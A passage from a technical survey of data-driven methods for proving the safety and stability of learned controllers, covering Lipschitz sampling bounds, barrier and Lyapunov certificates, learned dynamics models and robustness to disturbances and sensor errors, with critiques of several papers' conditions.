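where r lies between 0 and 1. Since B is negative inside the safe set, a smaller r is stricter, because it limits how quickly the state may approach the boundary. With r = 1, the condition says only that the state stays in the set.

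Suppose that training has produced a B that satisfies a stricter version at every sample, with a rate α ≤ r and a margin δ:

B(F(x_i)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x_i) − δ

Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the safe set into layers according to the value of B. In a layer where B is at most −s, the samples prove the condition with rate r if their covering radius within the layer is at most

(δ + (r − α)·s) / (L_B·(L_cl + 1 − r))

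To derive the bound for r = 1, let x be any state in the layer and x_i a sample from the same layer within distance τ of x. Then B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(x_i)) + L_B·L_cl·τ ≤ −(1 − α)·s − δ + L_B·L_cl·τ. The last expression is zero or less exactly when τ satisfies the bound.

With L_B = 1, L_cl = 1.55, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the radius for r = 1 is about 0.032 at the boundary and 0.32 at depth s = 0.5. In two dimensions, the deeper layer therefore needs a hundredth as many samples per unit of area as the boundary. With the original rate, r = α, the radius is about 0.020 everywhere, so both need the same number of samples per unit of area.

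The number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension under this scheme. For example, a round safe set of radius 1 with B(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 can be split into two layers at depth 0.1. With the same numbers, the scheme then needs about 29% as many samples as a uniform grid in two dimensions but 47% as many in six, where almost half of the volume lies in the outer layer. More layers reduce the number of samples further, but the outermost layer still needs the finest spacing.

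### Learning the safe set along with the barrier function

So far the designer has had to guess a form for B whose safe set suits the system. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) learn the set from one-step experiments. At each sampled state x_j they may try several actions and record the resulting states. They join the sampled states into simplices, as Hsieh and colleagues do, and let the barrier function W be affine on each simplex, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. The safe set is where W ≤ 0.

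A neural network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is also piecewise affine. Strong and colleagues therefore treat W as such a network but optimise its corner values instead of its weights. They can then impose the barrier condition as a hard constraint, whereas ordinary training could only penalise violations.

On simplex i, at least one of the actions tried at each corner x_j must lead to a next state x_j⁺ with

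W(x_j⁺) − γ_i·W(x_j) + b·L·c_i < 0

Here γ_i ≥ 0 is a constant for that simplex, b bounds the slope of W, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the next state in the state and action jointly. The diameter c_i is the largest distance between two corners, measured in states and actions together. The margin must therefore be larger when neighbouring corners need very different actions.

To extend the condition to a state x inside the simplex, we write x as a weighted average of the corners and apply the same weighted average of their actions. This state-action pair is within c_i of every corner's pair, so W at the next state is at most W(x_j⁺) + b·L·c_i for each corner j. Because W is affine on the simplex, the weighted average of these bounds is below γ_i·W(x). If W(x) ≤ 0, the next state is therefore also in the safe set. This argument adds no margin for the change in W(x) itself, so it avoids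 the "+ 1" that makes the basic grid rule wasteful. It also uses the size of each simplex instead of one covering radius for the whole region.

The number γ_i sets how strict the condition is. Inside the safe set, the condition is loosest at γ_i = 0, where it requires only that the next state be safe with some margin. Outside the safe set, W is positive, and a large γ_i makes the condition almost trivial to satisfy, which is acceptable because nothing has to be proved there. A simplex that straddles the boundary is the hardest case because the same γ_i must work for corners on both sides.

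The optimiser must find W and the γ_i together, and their product makes the problem non-convex. Strong and colleagues solve a sequence of convex problems that converges to a local optimum, so the resulting safe set may be smaller than the best available. When more experiments are possible, they also use further sampling to enlarge the set.

### Building the margin into neural-network training

An engineer who wants both a neural controller and a neural certificate can build the validity condition into their training. *Neural Controller for Incremental Stability of Unknown Continuous-time Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) does this for incremental stability, a stronger property than ordinary stability. In an incrementally stable system, any two trajectories that receive the same external command converge towards each other, wherever they start.

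The certificate V(x, x̂) of Basu and colleagues measures the gap between two states. It must lie between k₁·|x − x̂|^γ₁ and k₂·|x − x̂|^γ₂, where the user picks the constants. Along two trajectories it must also decay at a fixed rate, apart from an allowance for different commands. Since the samples cover only a bounded region, the state must not leave it. The researchers therefore choose a barrier function h that is zero on the edge of the region and positive inside, and they train the controller so that h never falls at a rate greater than a fixed multiple of its value.

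The training has four steps:

1. The user fixes Lipschitz constants for V, for the gradient of V and for the controller. Together with the constants of the dynamics, they give one constant L that covers all the conditions.
2. The required margin is L·τ. It is known before training begins, because it depends only on L and the covering radius.
3. The loss adds up the amounts by which the conditions miss this margin at the samples, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce it.
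4. Training stops when the loss is zero. Every sampled condition then holds with margin L·τ, which is the validity condition, so no separate verification has to follow.

The conditions concern rates of change, but the simulator returns states, so Basu and colleagues let the system run for a short time Δ and divide the change in V by Δ. If the state moves at a speed of at most M, it travels at most M·Δ in that time, and the true rate of change of V varies by at most this distance times the rate's Lipschitz constant. They add this error bound to the condition on V, so the method needs a bound on the system's speed as well as the Lipschitz constants.

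The margin is correct only if the trained networks' Lipschitz constants don't exceed the values fixed in the first step. For each value, Basu and colleagues build a matrix from the network's weights. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the network's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that value. They add the negative logarithm of the matrix's determinant to the loss. This term grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero from above. Training has to start with weights small enough that the matrices meet the eigenvalue condition. A positive determinant doesn't rule out an even number of negative eigenvalues, so an engineer should also compute the smallest eigenvalue after training.

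The gradient of V needs its own Lipschitz constant because V changes at the rate ∇V·f, which can vary between two states even if f is the same at both. A low Lipschitz constant for the controller reduces the required margin, but the controller may then not react strongly enough to perform its task.

The idea is sound, but the printed conditions contain two errors. One is in the condition on the barrier function h, which subtracts the error of the estimated rate where a proof has to add it, so the condition can pass at states where h falls too fast. In one of the paper's examples, a single-joint robot arm, the region is a square in angle and velocity. If the arm is at the largest permitted angle and still moving outwards, it leaves the square under any torque, because torque changes the velocity but does not immediately change the angle. A correct check must therefore fail, but the paper reports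 a guarantee.

Pairs of neighbouring samples cause the other error, much as the target does in a stability proof. V must be above its lower bound and below its upper bound, each by the margin. In the paper's example with one state variable, the margin is about 0.0065 and k₂ = 1, so the two states in a pair must be at least 0.013 apart to satisfy both conditions. Neighbouring samples are at most 0.0032 apart, so the loss cannot be zero over all pairs. Leaving out close pairs would remove this conflict, but the proof would then show at most that trajectories end up near each other.

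### Transferring a controller to another system

The same technique can carry a controller from one system, the source, to another, the target. The source might be a simple vehicle model whose controller is already proved safe, and the target a more detailed model. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks for this. The interface network computes an action for the target from both systems' states and the source's action. The network V gives each pair of states, one from each system, a score between 0 and 1. A pair counts as related if its score is at least 0.5 and the two systems' outputs, such as the vehicles' positions, are within a distance ε of each other.

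Every starting state of the source must have a related starting state in the target system, and related pairs must stay related after each step, whatever action the source takes. If both conditions hold, the outputs of the two systems stay within ε of each other forever. A controller that keeps the source's output more than ε from every unsafe output then also keeps the target system safe. The designer doesn't have to write down what the controller is meant to achieve, but the source must run in simulation alongside the target system.

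Nadali and colleagues check these conditions on a grid of pairs, with a margin η on the score. If L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, one of their validity conditions is L_V·τ ≤ η. In their double-pendulum example the two sides are 0.09975 and 0.1, so the condition barely holds. Two further inequalities cover the outputs and the next step, using the Lipschitz constants of both systems and both networks. Basu and colleagues fix the networks' constants in advance, whereas Nadali and colleagues compute upper bounds on them from the current weights during training and stop when all the conditions hold with those bounds. Because each sample is a pair of states, the grid has as many dimensions as both systems combined, and the vehicle example uses 50 million pairs.

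The printed requirement for the next step is too strong. A related sample must score at least 0.5 + η, and the score must then rise by another η. With the vehicle's η of 0.3, the score would have to reach at least 1.1, which is impossible. Requiring 0.5 + η of the next pair would be enough, provided the Lipschitz term for the step is at most η. For the vehicle, that term is about 0.026.

### Computing a controller on a finite abstraction

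Engineers can also use Lipschitz bounds and experiments to build a finite abstraction, which is a finite graph that replaces the continuous system. They divide the region into cells, pick a finite list of actions, and run one experiment from each cell centre with each action. If every state in a cell lies within τ of the centre, then every possible next state under that action lies in a ball of radius L_x·τ around the observed one. The graph gets an arrow from that cell to each cell that the ball touches.

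For example, take the pendulum model x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.1u(t) and cells of width 0.1 centred at 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on. From the centre 0.2, the action u = −1 leads to 0.11. With L_x = 1.05 and τ = 0.05, from any state in the cell, the next state lies between 0.0575 and 0.1625. The arrows therefore point to the cells centred at 0.1 and 0.2.

An algorithm can now compute a safe controller. It starts with all cells that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly deletes any cell where every action has at least one arrow leading out of the remaining set, until no more cells can be deleted. Each remaining cell has at least one action that keeps the system within the remaining cells, and the controller looks up that action. Since the action is constant within a cell, the constants L_u and L_π are not needed, and the action may change abruptly between cells.

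Samari and colleagues call such an abstraction sound because it includes everything the real system can do. They report that Ajeleye and co-authors (2023) obtain deterministic guarantees this way for continuous-time systems with disturbances. Abstractions also support tasks beyond safety, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. As with other grids, the computation required grows quickly as state variables are added, and the number of actions multiplies it.

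Basu and colleagues want incremental stability partly because it allows a stronger kind of abstraction. If trajectories converge, the error from rounding a state to its cell centre shrinks over time, so the abstraction needs only one transition per cell and action. Such an abstraction is complete, meaning that, up to the chosen precision, a working controller exists for it exactly when one exists for the real system.

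### When the search fails

If a sound abstraction has no safe controller, the real system may still have one, because some of the abstraction's transitions may never happen in the real system. Similarly, Basu et al. and Nadali et al. say that the property may still hold if training doesn't converge. A finer grid, a different network or other constants might succeed.

With polynomial B, the problem is convex. The sampled problem has fewer constraints than the robust one, so its minimum μ* cannot be higher than the robust minimum. If μ* is positive, no barrier function of the chosen form exists within the permitted coefficients. If μ* is negative but above −L_g·τ, the samples are too sparse or the Lipschitz constant is too loose to determine whether one exists. Training a neural network cannot distinguish these cases, because gradient descent may stop at a poor local optimum.

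Most of these methods also need a separate experiment from each chosen state. These experiments must be repeated whenever training changes the controller, because its actions change and the earlier results no longer describe the closed loop. In the one-variable example of Basu and colleagues, covering the states and commands at the stated radius takes at least 982 × 313, or about 307,000, experiments for each version of the controller. Strong and colleagues avoid the repetition by recording a fixed set of actions at each state once. Their samples don't have to form a regular grid, so they can also cut a longer trajectory into single steps and use each one. But the simplices are large where the trajectory rarely went, and the margin b·L·c_i may be too large there for any barrier function to meet.

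## Guarantees through a learned model with bounded error

With a learned model of the dynamics, the engineer does not need new experiments each time training changes the controller. The engineer runs experiments once, at many combinations of state and action, fits a model that predicts the system's response to any action, and then tests each candidate controller on the model. The model is never exactly right, so the proof has to allow for its error at every state and action, including those nobody sampled.

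### From errors at the samples to errors everywhere

Let z = (x, u) be a state and an action taken together. As before, f̂ is the fitted model, L and L̂ are Lipschitz constants of f and f̂, and α is the model's largest error at any sample. The covering radius τ now refers to pairs z, so the samples must cover n + m dimensions, where m is the number of action variables. The earlier bound on the model's error then holds for every pair z, with τ in place of the distance to the nearest sample:

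‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ α + (L + L̂)·τ

Call this bound E. The true next state lies within E of the predicted one, so V at the true next state exceeds V at the predicted one by at most L_V·E. The true system therefore satisfies the decrease condition wherever

V(f̂(x, π(x))) − V(x) < −L_V·E

In continuous time, the corresponding condition is ∇V(x)·f̂(x, π(x)) < −M·E, where M bounds the size of ∇V. Every function in these inequalities has a known formula, so a solver can check them at all states, which was impossible for the original condition.

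For the pendulum loop F(x) = 0.55x with V(x) = |x|, the example values L = 1.06, L̂ = 1.2, τ = 0.01 and α = 0.002 give E = 0.002 + 2.26 × 0.01 ≈ 0.025. The true system lowers V by 0.45·|x| in a step, but the model may predict a decrease that is smaller by up to E. Since the condition requires the predicted decrease to exceed E, the check is certain to succeed only where 0.45·|x| > 2E, that is, at leans of more than about 0.11. Closer to the target, a proof needs a more accurate model or another argument.

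### One network for the dynamics and one for the Lyapunov function

Zhou and colleagues build a complete continuous-time design method on this bound. They first train a network with one hidden layer to predict the system's rate of change from the state and the action. They then train a second network, which represents V, together with a controller of the form u = C·tanh(kx + b). The tanh, scaled by C, keeps the action within the motor's limits. The initial k comes from a standard linear controller for the system's linearisation at the target.

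The training loss penalises states where V is not positive or where V rises according to the model. It also penalises a large gradient of V, because the required decrease is the gradient bound times the model error. After training, Zhou and colleagues compute an allowance β that exceeds this product, M·E, and use dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, to search for a state outside a small ball around the target where V ≤ 0 or ∇V·f̂ ≥ −β. If the solver finds a candidate, they add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold throughout the region outside the ball. The solver's finite precision can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may never find a valid V.

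For the pendulum, the paper reports L < 33.214, L̂ = 633.806, τ = 0.00005, α = 0.005 and M = 0.51. These give E ≈ 0.038 and M·E ≈ 0.0196, just under the chosen β = 0.02. More than 80% of E comes from L̂·τ, the term that accounts for the network's own steepness. L̂ could in principle be much smaller, since Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of norm, some network approximates f as closely as desired with a Lipschitz constant barely above L. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a network, and here the computed bound for the network is 19 times the bound for the system.

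The reported τ is too small to be credible as a covering radius. The region is a disc of radius 4 in angle and velocity, and the torque ranges from −20 to 20. Covering that volume with balls of radius 0.00005 takes at least 3.8 × 10^15 samples. Even covering only the pairs (x, π(x)) that the final controller produces would take more than 6 billion. The largest data set the paper describes has 9 million samples. Spread evenly over the pendulum's states and torques, these would give τ ≈ 0.05 and E ≈ 35, almost a thousand times too large. The theorem is unaffected, but these numbers do not establish its premise. Zhou and colleagues also tested their Lyapunov functions on the true equations, which were available because the systems were simulated, and observed that the functions were valid.

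### What the method must know in advance

The method needs L, the linearised system and measurements without noise. In *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) object that a method for unknown systems should not depend on knowing the first two. The pendulum example supports this objection, since its L of 33.214 is exactly what the true equation of motion gives. They also point out that the fitted model may not have a Lyapunov function, so the search for V can fail even when a suitable controller exists for the real system.

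Min and colleagues remove this last problem by building stability into the model. They train a model f̂, a controller π and a function V at the same time, and replace f̂(x, u) by

f̂(x, u) − ∇V(x)·max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x, π(x)) + a·V(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

where a > 0 is a chosen decay rate. If V already falls fast enough under the controller, the correction is zero. Otherwise it removes just enough of the motion in the direction of ∇V for V to fall at the rate a·V(x). The corrected model is therefore stable under its controller for any network weights.

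To carry stability over to the true system, Min and colleagues use the same error bound, including the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, so their criticism of that assumption also applies to their own theorem. They do not need the linearisation because they prove a weaker result, that the true trajectory reaches a ball of radius r around the origin. V is at least ε·‖x‖² by construction, so outside this ball V decreases under the model at a rate of at least a·ε·r². If this rate exceeds M·E, the true trajectory must reach the ball. On a bounded region, the trajectory must also stay in the region until then, which is guaranteed if it starts in a level set of V that fits inside. Halving r requires reducing E to roughly a quarter. One advantage is that E has to bound the model error only at the pairs (x, π(x)), and the training loss gives extra weight to samples whose action is close to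 π(x).

The model's stability alone is no evidence that the physical system is stable, because Min and colleagues obtain it even with random weights, before any training. A model that fits well is more useful, but its stability still doesn't guarantee the system's if the engineer has only estimated the model's error from test data. The largest error at the test points may be much smaller than the largest error anywhere. In the pendulum example, replacing E ≈ 0.038 with the sampled error of 0.005 would cut the required decrease from about 0.02 to 0.0026. This would make the solver's task easier, but the result would hold only if the model's error never exceeds 0.005, which would still need to be proved.

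### Replacing the Lipschitz constant with a list of functions

The August 2026 paper *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* starts from different prior knowledge. It assumes that the dynamics are a combination of functions the engineer can list:

f(x, u) = A·Z(x, u)

Z is the known list and the matrix A contains the unknown coefficients. For the pendulum, the list consists of the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. A list may include functions that do not affect the dynamics, and their coefficients are then zero.

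If the measurements have no noise and the recorded values of Z form a matrix of full row rank, linear algebra gives A exactly. Four suitable samples are enough for the pendulum. With A known exactly, the model error is zero at every state and action, including those far from the data, so the proof needs neither a covering radius nor a Lipschitz constant. The rest of the method resembles that of Zhou and colleagues, including the small ball that the solver excludes.

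With noisy readings of the rate of change, many matrices A are consistent with the data, and the method certifies all of them together. The model's prediction at x is a weighted sum of the recorded rates of change, f̂(x) = X·w(x), where the columns of X are the T readings and the vector w(x) holds the weights. If D is the matrix of unknown reading errors, the true rate is (X − D)·w(x). The engineer supplies a matrix Δ that limits the errors, in the sense that ΔΔᵀ − DDᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. It is then sufficient that, for some number s > 0,

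2·∇V(x)·f̂(x) + s·‖Δᵀ∇V(x)‖² + ‖w(x)‖²/s < 0

With the best s for a given state, this condition requires ∇V·f̂ to be below −‖Δᵀ∇V‖·‖w‖. The paper uses a single s for all states and trains it along with the networks. As with the Lipschitz bound, the required decrease is a gradient times an error, but here the error depends on the state. In the paper's examples, every listed function is zero at the target, so w(x) shrinks to zero there. The required decrease then shrinks in proportion to the square of the distance to the target. A quadratic Lyapunov function also falls at a rate proportional to the square of that distance, so the noise does not by itself prevent a proof that holds all the way to the target.

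The paper therefore doesn't need the linearisation in advance. It computes the linearisation from the identified model, finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and checks that this function is valid on a set containing the excluded ball. The check requires a bound on the curvature of the closed loop, but the paper again only estimates this bound, by taking the largest value at densely drawn samples. The samples also come only from the excluded ball, whereas trajectories that start there may pass through a somewhat larger set. Because the formulas are known, interval arithmetic could fix both defects by bounding the curvature over the whole set.

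Assuming that the list is complete is stronger than assuming a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that the hinge has dry friction, which depends on the direction of motion, and the list has no term for it. Without noise, extra samples would usually reveal the omission, since no matrix A would fit them all. With noise, the missing term can be mistaken for measurement error, and the certificate may then be wrong at states where the term is larger. More data doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of noise, because the set of possible errors includes some that are all in the same direction and don't average out. The paper reports that certification gets harder as the number of samples grows, although it still succeeded with 1,000.

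### Gaussian processes and safe expansion

Berkenkamp and colleagues let the measurements have random noise and ask for less prior knowledge about the form of the dynamics. They describe the dynamics, a known rough model h plus its unknown error g, with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for every pair. The standard deviation is small close to the data and grows away from it. With a suitable factor β, the true next state lies within β·σ(x, u) of the prediction, so V at the next state is at most

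U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·β·σ(x, u)

This bound replaces the exact observation in the grid rule. At every grid point x_i, the policy's action must satisfy U(x_i, π(x_i)) < V(x_i) − L_g·τ. The Gaussian process accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics, and the Lipschitz margin L_g·τ accounts for the states between grid points. The condition can be checked at grid points where no one has run an experiment.

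The purpose of the method is to learn on the real system without ever leaving the region of attraction. It starts from a policy that is known to stabilise a small region, and then repeats four steps:

1. It improves the policy and finds the largest level c for which the grid check succeeds on the set V ≤ c.
2. It collects the state-action pairs that start in this set and have U(x, u) ≤ c. Any of these actions is safe to try once, because the next state is still in the region from which the current policy returns to the target.
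3. Among these pairs, it picks the one with the widest interval for V at the next state, drives the system there and applies the action.
4. It adds the measurement to the Gaussian process, which narrows the intervals and may allow a larger c.

The theoretical version uses Lipschitz constants to decide which new pairs are safe. Suppose c = 0.5, U = 0.4 at a pair already known to be safe, and V at the next state changes by at most 1.05 per unit of change in the pair. Every pair within (0.5 − 0.4)/1.05 ≈ 0.095 of that pair is then also safe to try, provided its state is inside the level set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this version eventually explores at least as much as an idealised learner that knows V at the next state to within a chosen accuracy throughout the safe set. Their practical algorithm lacks this exploration guarantee but keeps the safety guarantee.

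The guarantee is probabilistic because the noise is random, and an unlucky run of readings can pull the prediction away from the truth by more than β·σ. The theory sets

β = B + 4s·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where B bounds a norm that measures the size and roughness of g, s is the noise level, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about g. With this β, the bounds hold at all states and actions and in all rounds together, with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk therefore doesn't add up as learning continues. But the probability covers only the noise. The engineer still has to supply B, and if the true g is rougher than B allows, the stated confidence no longer applies.

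In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β too conservative and fixed it at 2. They note that this gives high confidence at each state separately, not at all states jointly. A grid can have thousands of points, and a stability proof fails if V rises at even one of them, so the theorem's full guarantee doesn't apply to the experiment.

### Keeping plans close to the data

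A model need not be accurate everywhere if the controller uses it only where it is accurate. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to robots that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Instead of adding L and L̂, they use a single Lipschitz constant L_r for the difference f − f̂, which gives the error bound

ε = α + L_r·τ

The trusted domain is the set of all state-action pairs within a radius r of some training sample, excluding samples that the model fits badly. A planned pair should lie deep enough inside this domain that an error of ε cannot carry the robot out of it. This is difficult to check in general because the domain is a union of many balls. But if L_r < 1 and r > α/(1 − L_r), then r exceeds ε, and it is enough that one sample lies within r − ε of the planned pair. For example, if L_r = 0.2 and α = 0.1, r must be greater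 than 0.125. Choosing r = 0.2 gives ε ≤ 0.14, and every planned pair must then be within 0.06 of a sample.

If the robot replayed the planned actions, errors could accumulate from step to step. Knuth and colleagues therefore correct the action at every step. When the robot is slightly off the plan, the controller solves for the action that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. The true system then arrives within ε of that state, however far along the plan it is. The correction requires at least as many action variables as state variables, which rules out the pendulum, with its two state variables and one motor. The model must also be linear in the action, so that the controller only has to solve a linear equation. Two further Lipschitz constants, for the two parts of the model, determine whether a solution exists within the motors' limits for every state within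 ε of the plan.

The planner builds a path out of steps that pass these checks and keeps every obstacle more than ε away. If the robot can hold its final state under the model, it stays close to the goal afterwards. Knuth and colleagues estimate all three constants from samples, and each estimate is meant to be high enough with probability ρ. The guarantee then holds with probability ρ³, or about 93% for their ρ of 0.975. This probability applies to the entire plan rather than to each step, because if the constants are high enough, the guarantee covers every step.

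The printed check leaves a margin of ε for the error in the state but none for the change in the action, so a corrected state-action pair can fall outside the trusted domain, where the error bound doesn't apply. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a unit of action moves the state by about 0.2 per step, so removing an error of ε takes a change in action of about 5ε. If v is the largest correction the paper's formula allows, requiring a sample within r − √(ε² + v²) of the planned pair would keep the corrected pair inside the trusted domain, but it would also make the usable domain smaller.

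### When subtracting a model helps

If the engineer knows only L and L̂, the difference f − f̂ may have a Lipschitz constant as large as L + L̂, so the direct method of Hsieh and colleagues gives the tighter bound. Subtracting a model helps if the engineer knows that the difference has a constant L_r smaller than L.

In that case the sample can also correct the model. Let z_i be a sample at distance d from z. The model's error at z_i is known from the measurement, and it changes by at most L_r·d on the way to z. The true f(z) therefore lies within L_r·d of

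f̂(z) + (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))

The term α no longer appears, and setting f̂ = 0 recovers the direct method. In the two-dimensional example of Knuth and colleagues, the estimated L_r is about 0.12, while the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is around 1.

Suppose an engineer has the rough model h(x, u) = x + 0.1u for the pendulum's lean. She knows the true slope is between 1 and 1.1 with respect to x, and between 0.098 and 0.102 with respect to u. For a policy with L_π = 5, the direct method needs the constant 1.1 + 0.102 × 5 = 1.61. Subtracting h reduces the constant to 0.1 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.11, so the samples can be almost 15 times as far apart. With similar constants, this would reduce the number of samples by a factor of about 200 for a system with two state variables, and about ten million for a system with six. The advantage is greater for steep controllers, because L_π now multiplies only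 the error in the torque's effect.

A small prediction error does not ensure a small L_r, the Lipschitz constant of the error. The model f̂(x) = f(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x) is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its error has a slope of up to 10. Neural networks can behave this way between their training points. If the constant of 634 for the pendulum network of Zhou and colleagues were tight, L_r would be at least 634 − 33 = 601, and the proof would work better without the model. Since 634 is only an upper bound, the true L_r may be far lower, but a deterministic proof would need evidence for that. For a physical model with uncertain parameters, known parameter ranges provide this evidence. For a network fitted to data alone, the engineer usually has to estimate L_r, as Knuth and colleagues do.

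## Guarantees from trajectories, disturbances and corrupted sensors

The grid and barrier methods check a single step at every state. An engineer can also start from one complete run of the system and use Lipschitz constants to bound how far any similar run can stray from it. The same calculation covers disturbances and wrong sensor readings, but the bound usually grows with time.

### How fast two trajectories separate

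Let d(t) be the distance between two trajectories of the same closed loop after t steps. Each step multiplies this distance by at most L_cl. If a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, also shifts one of the trajectories by up to ε at every step, then d(t+1) ≤ L_cl·d(t) + ε. The latest shift counts at its full size, the one before it may have grown by a factor L_cl, the one before that by L_cl², and so on. Adding up the series gives

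d(t) ≤ L_cl^t·d(0) + ε·(L_cl^t − 1)/(L_cl − 1)

With the pendulum's bound of L_cl = 1.55, an initial gap of 0.001 can reach 0.08 after 10 steps and about 6.4 after 20. If x is in radians, 6.4 is more than a full turn, so the bound is useless by then. A disturbance of 0.001 per step can add another 0.14 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 20. Proofs of this kind therefore suit short horizons. Keeping the same bound over ten more steps requires an initial gap 80 times smaller, which means about 6,400 times as many runs if they start from a two-dimensional grid.

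The problem disappears if L_cl is below 1, which makes the system contracting. The initial gap then shrinks toward zero, and the disturbance term never exceeds ε/(1 − L_cl), however long the system runs. In the stable loop F(x) = 0.55x, for example, an initial gap of 0.001 shrinks to 0.0000025 after 10 steps. The figure of 1.55 is much worse because it ignores the direction in which the controller pushes. The choice of norm also matters, since a stable system with several state variables can have a constant above 1 in one norm and below 1 in another. For this reason, Sun and colleagues train the measure of distance together with the controller.

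Methods that track sets of states, instead of multiplying by one constant, can have the same difficulty. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes such sets for neural-network models of a quadrotor. In discrete time, the sets stayed relatively tight over long horizons, but in continuous time they became much looser, and some grew to infinite volume. Splitting the sets into smaller pieces reduced the growth.

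### When a sensor reading is wrong

Suppose the true state is x but the sensor reports x + e, where the error e has size at most ε. The controller applies π(x + e) instead of π(x), which changes the action by at most L_π·ε and the next state by at most L_u·L_π·ε. For the pendulum, L_π = 5 and L_u = 0.1, so a sensor error of 0.02 changes the torque by at most 0.1 and the next state by at most 0.01. A smaller L_π makes the system less sensitive to sensor error, which is one reason to train policies with a bounded constant.

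An attacker may corrupt the reading at every step. To bound the total effect, let d(t) be the distance between the attacked trajectory and the one that correct readings would have produced. By the triangle inequality,

d(t+1) ≤ L_x·d(t) + L_u·L_π·(d(t) + ε) = L_cl·d(t) + L_u·L_π·ε

The attack therefore acts like a disturbance of size L_u·L_π·ε per step. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 1.4 after 10 steps. So a small effect on each step does not guarantee that the trajectory stays close to the intended one.

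A certificate with a margin gives a much stronger result. In the barrier example with four samples, no state within the limit of 0.5 could move beyond 0.4 in one step, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Since L_u·L_π = 0.5, a sensor error of up to 0.2 shifts the next state by at most 0.1, so it cannot push the pendulum past the limit. The same argument applies at every step, so the guarantee holds for all time and for any sequence of such errors the attacker chooses.

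Convergence to the target is harder to protect. For the stable loop, V(x) = |x| falls by 0.45·|x| per step when the readings are correct, and the attack can raise it by 0.5·ε, so V falls only while |x| exceeds about 1.11·ε. An attacker who always reports a lean that is ε too small can hold the pendulum at that distance from upright.

These results assume a bound on the error in the whole reported state. If the controller computes velocity from two angle readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, an error of 0.02 radians in each can change the velocity by 4 radians per second, and ε must be large enough to include this error. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can replace the reading with any value. The motor might then apply any torque it can produce, and the wrong torque would push an inverted pendulum past its limit if it were already close.

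### Certifying a learned policy from one simulated run

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the separation bound to reach-avoid problems, in which a system must reach a target set without violating a constraint along the way. In one example, a drone must overtake another drone without entering its airflow. The designer supplies a function r that is positive exactly in the target set and a function c that is positive exactly where the constraints hold.

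A trajectory succeeds at time t if r is positive at t and c has been positive up to then. Li and colleagues score the trajectory at time t by the smaller of γ^t·r(x_t) and the lowest value of γ^s·c(x_s) over s ≤ t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value function V_γ(x) is the best score a controller can achieve from x under the worst disturbance, so it is positive exactly at the states from which success is possible. The discount leaves this set of states unchanged and makes V_γ the only solution of the recursive equation used for training. Without the discount, the equation can have other solutions that are positive at the wrong states. The discount also makes V_γ Lipschitz when γ·L_x < 1.

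The method has four steps:

1. A controller network and a disturbance network compete in simulation, while a third network learns the value function. The result suggests which starting states are promising, but it proves nothing, because training may settle on a poor solution.
2. From a chosen starting state, the learned controller runs for T steps in a simulation without disturbances. The engineer records the states x̄_t and the actions.
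3. Consider any start within ε_x of the chosen one, the same recorded actions, and disturbances of size up to ε_d. If L_d bounds the effect of a disturbance on the next state, the new trajectory stays within Δ_t = L_x^t·ε_x + L_d·ε_d·(1 + L_x + … + L_x^(t−1)) of the recorded one.
4. The true values of r and c are therefore at least r(x̄_t) − L_r·Δ_t and c(x̄_t) − L_c·Δ_t, where L_r and L_c are the Lipschitz constants of r and c. If the first bound is positive at some time t, and the second is positive at every time up to t, all these starts reach the target safely.

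Steps 1 and 2 need a simulator. Step 3 needs L_x, L_d and ε_d, which are properties of the physical system. ε_d must also cover any difference between the simulator and the real machine. L_r and L_c follow from the formulas for r and c. The proof needs no constant for any of the networks, so bad training can only shrink the certified set.

Because the actions are fixed in advance, the gap grows with L_x and not with L_cl. For the pendulum, L_x = 1.05, and an initial gap of 0.001 grows to at most 0.0027 after 20 steps instead of 6.4. The disadvantage is that a fixed sequence cannot react to disturbances. Li and colleagues give the example

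x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + 0.01·(u(t) + d(t)), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5

The system must get below −1 without falling to −2, and a controller that keeps measuring x can do this from any starting point between −2 and 0.5. With a fixed sequence of actions, the proof can work only from starting points below about −0.25. From higher starting points, disturbances that speed up the state's fall can carry it past −2 before it would have reached −1 under disturbances that slow the fall. The Lipschitz constants are exact in this example, so loose constants are not the cause of this limit.

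Fixed actions have an advantage against sensor attacks. The first reading must be within ε_x of the true state, but later readings cannot affect the outcome because the controller does not use them. If the controller computes a new certificate as it runs, each reading it uses for this must also be within ε_x of the true state.

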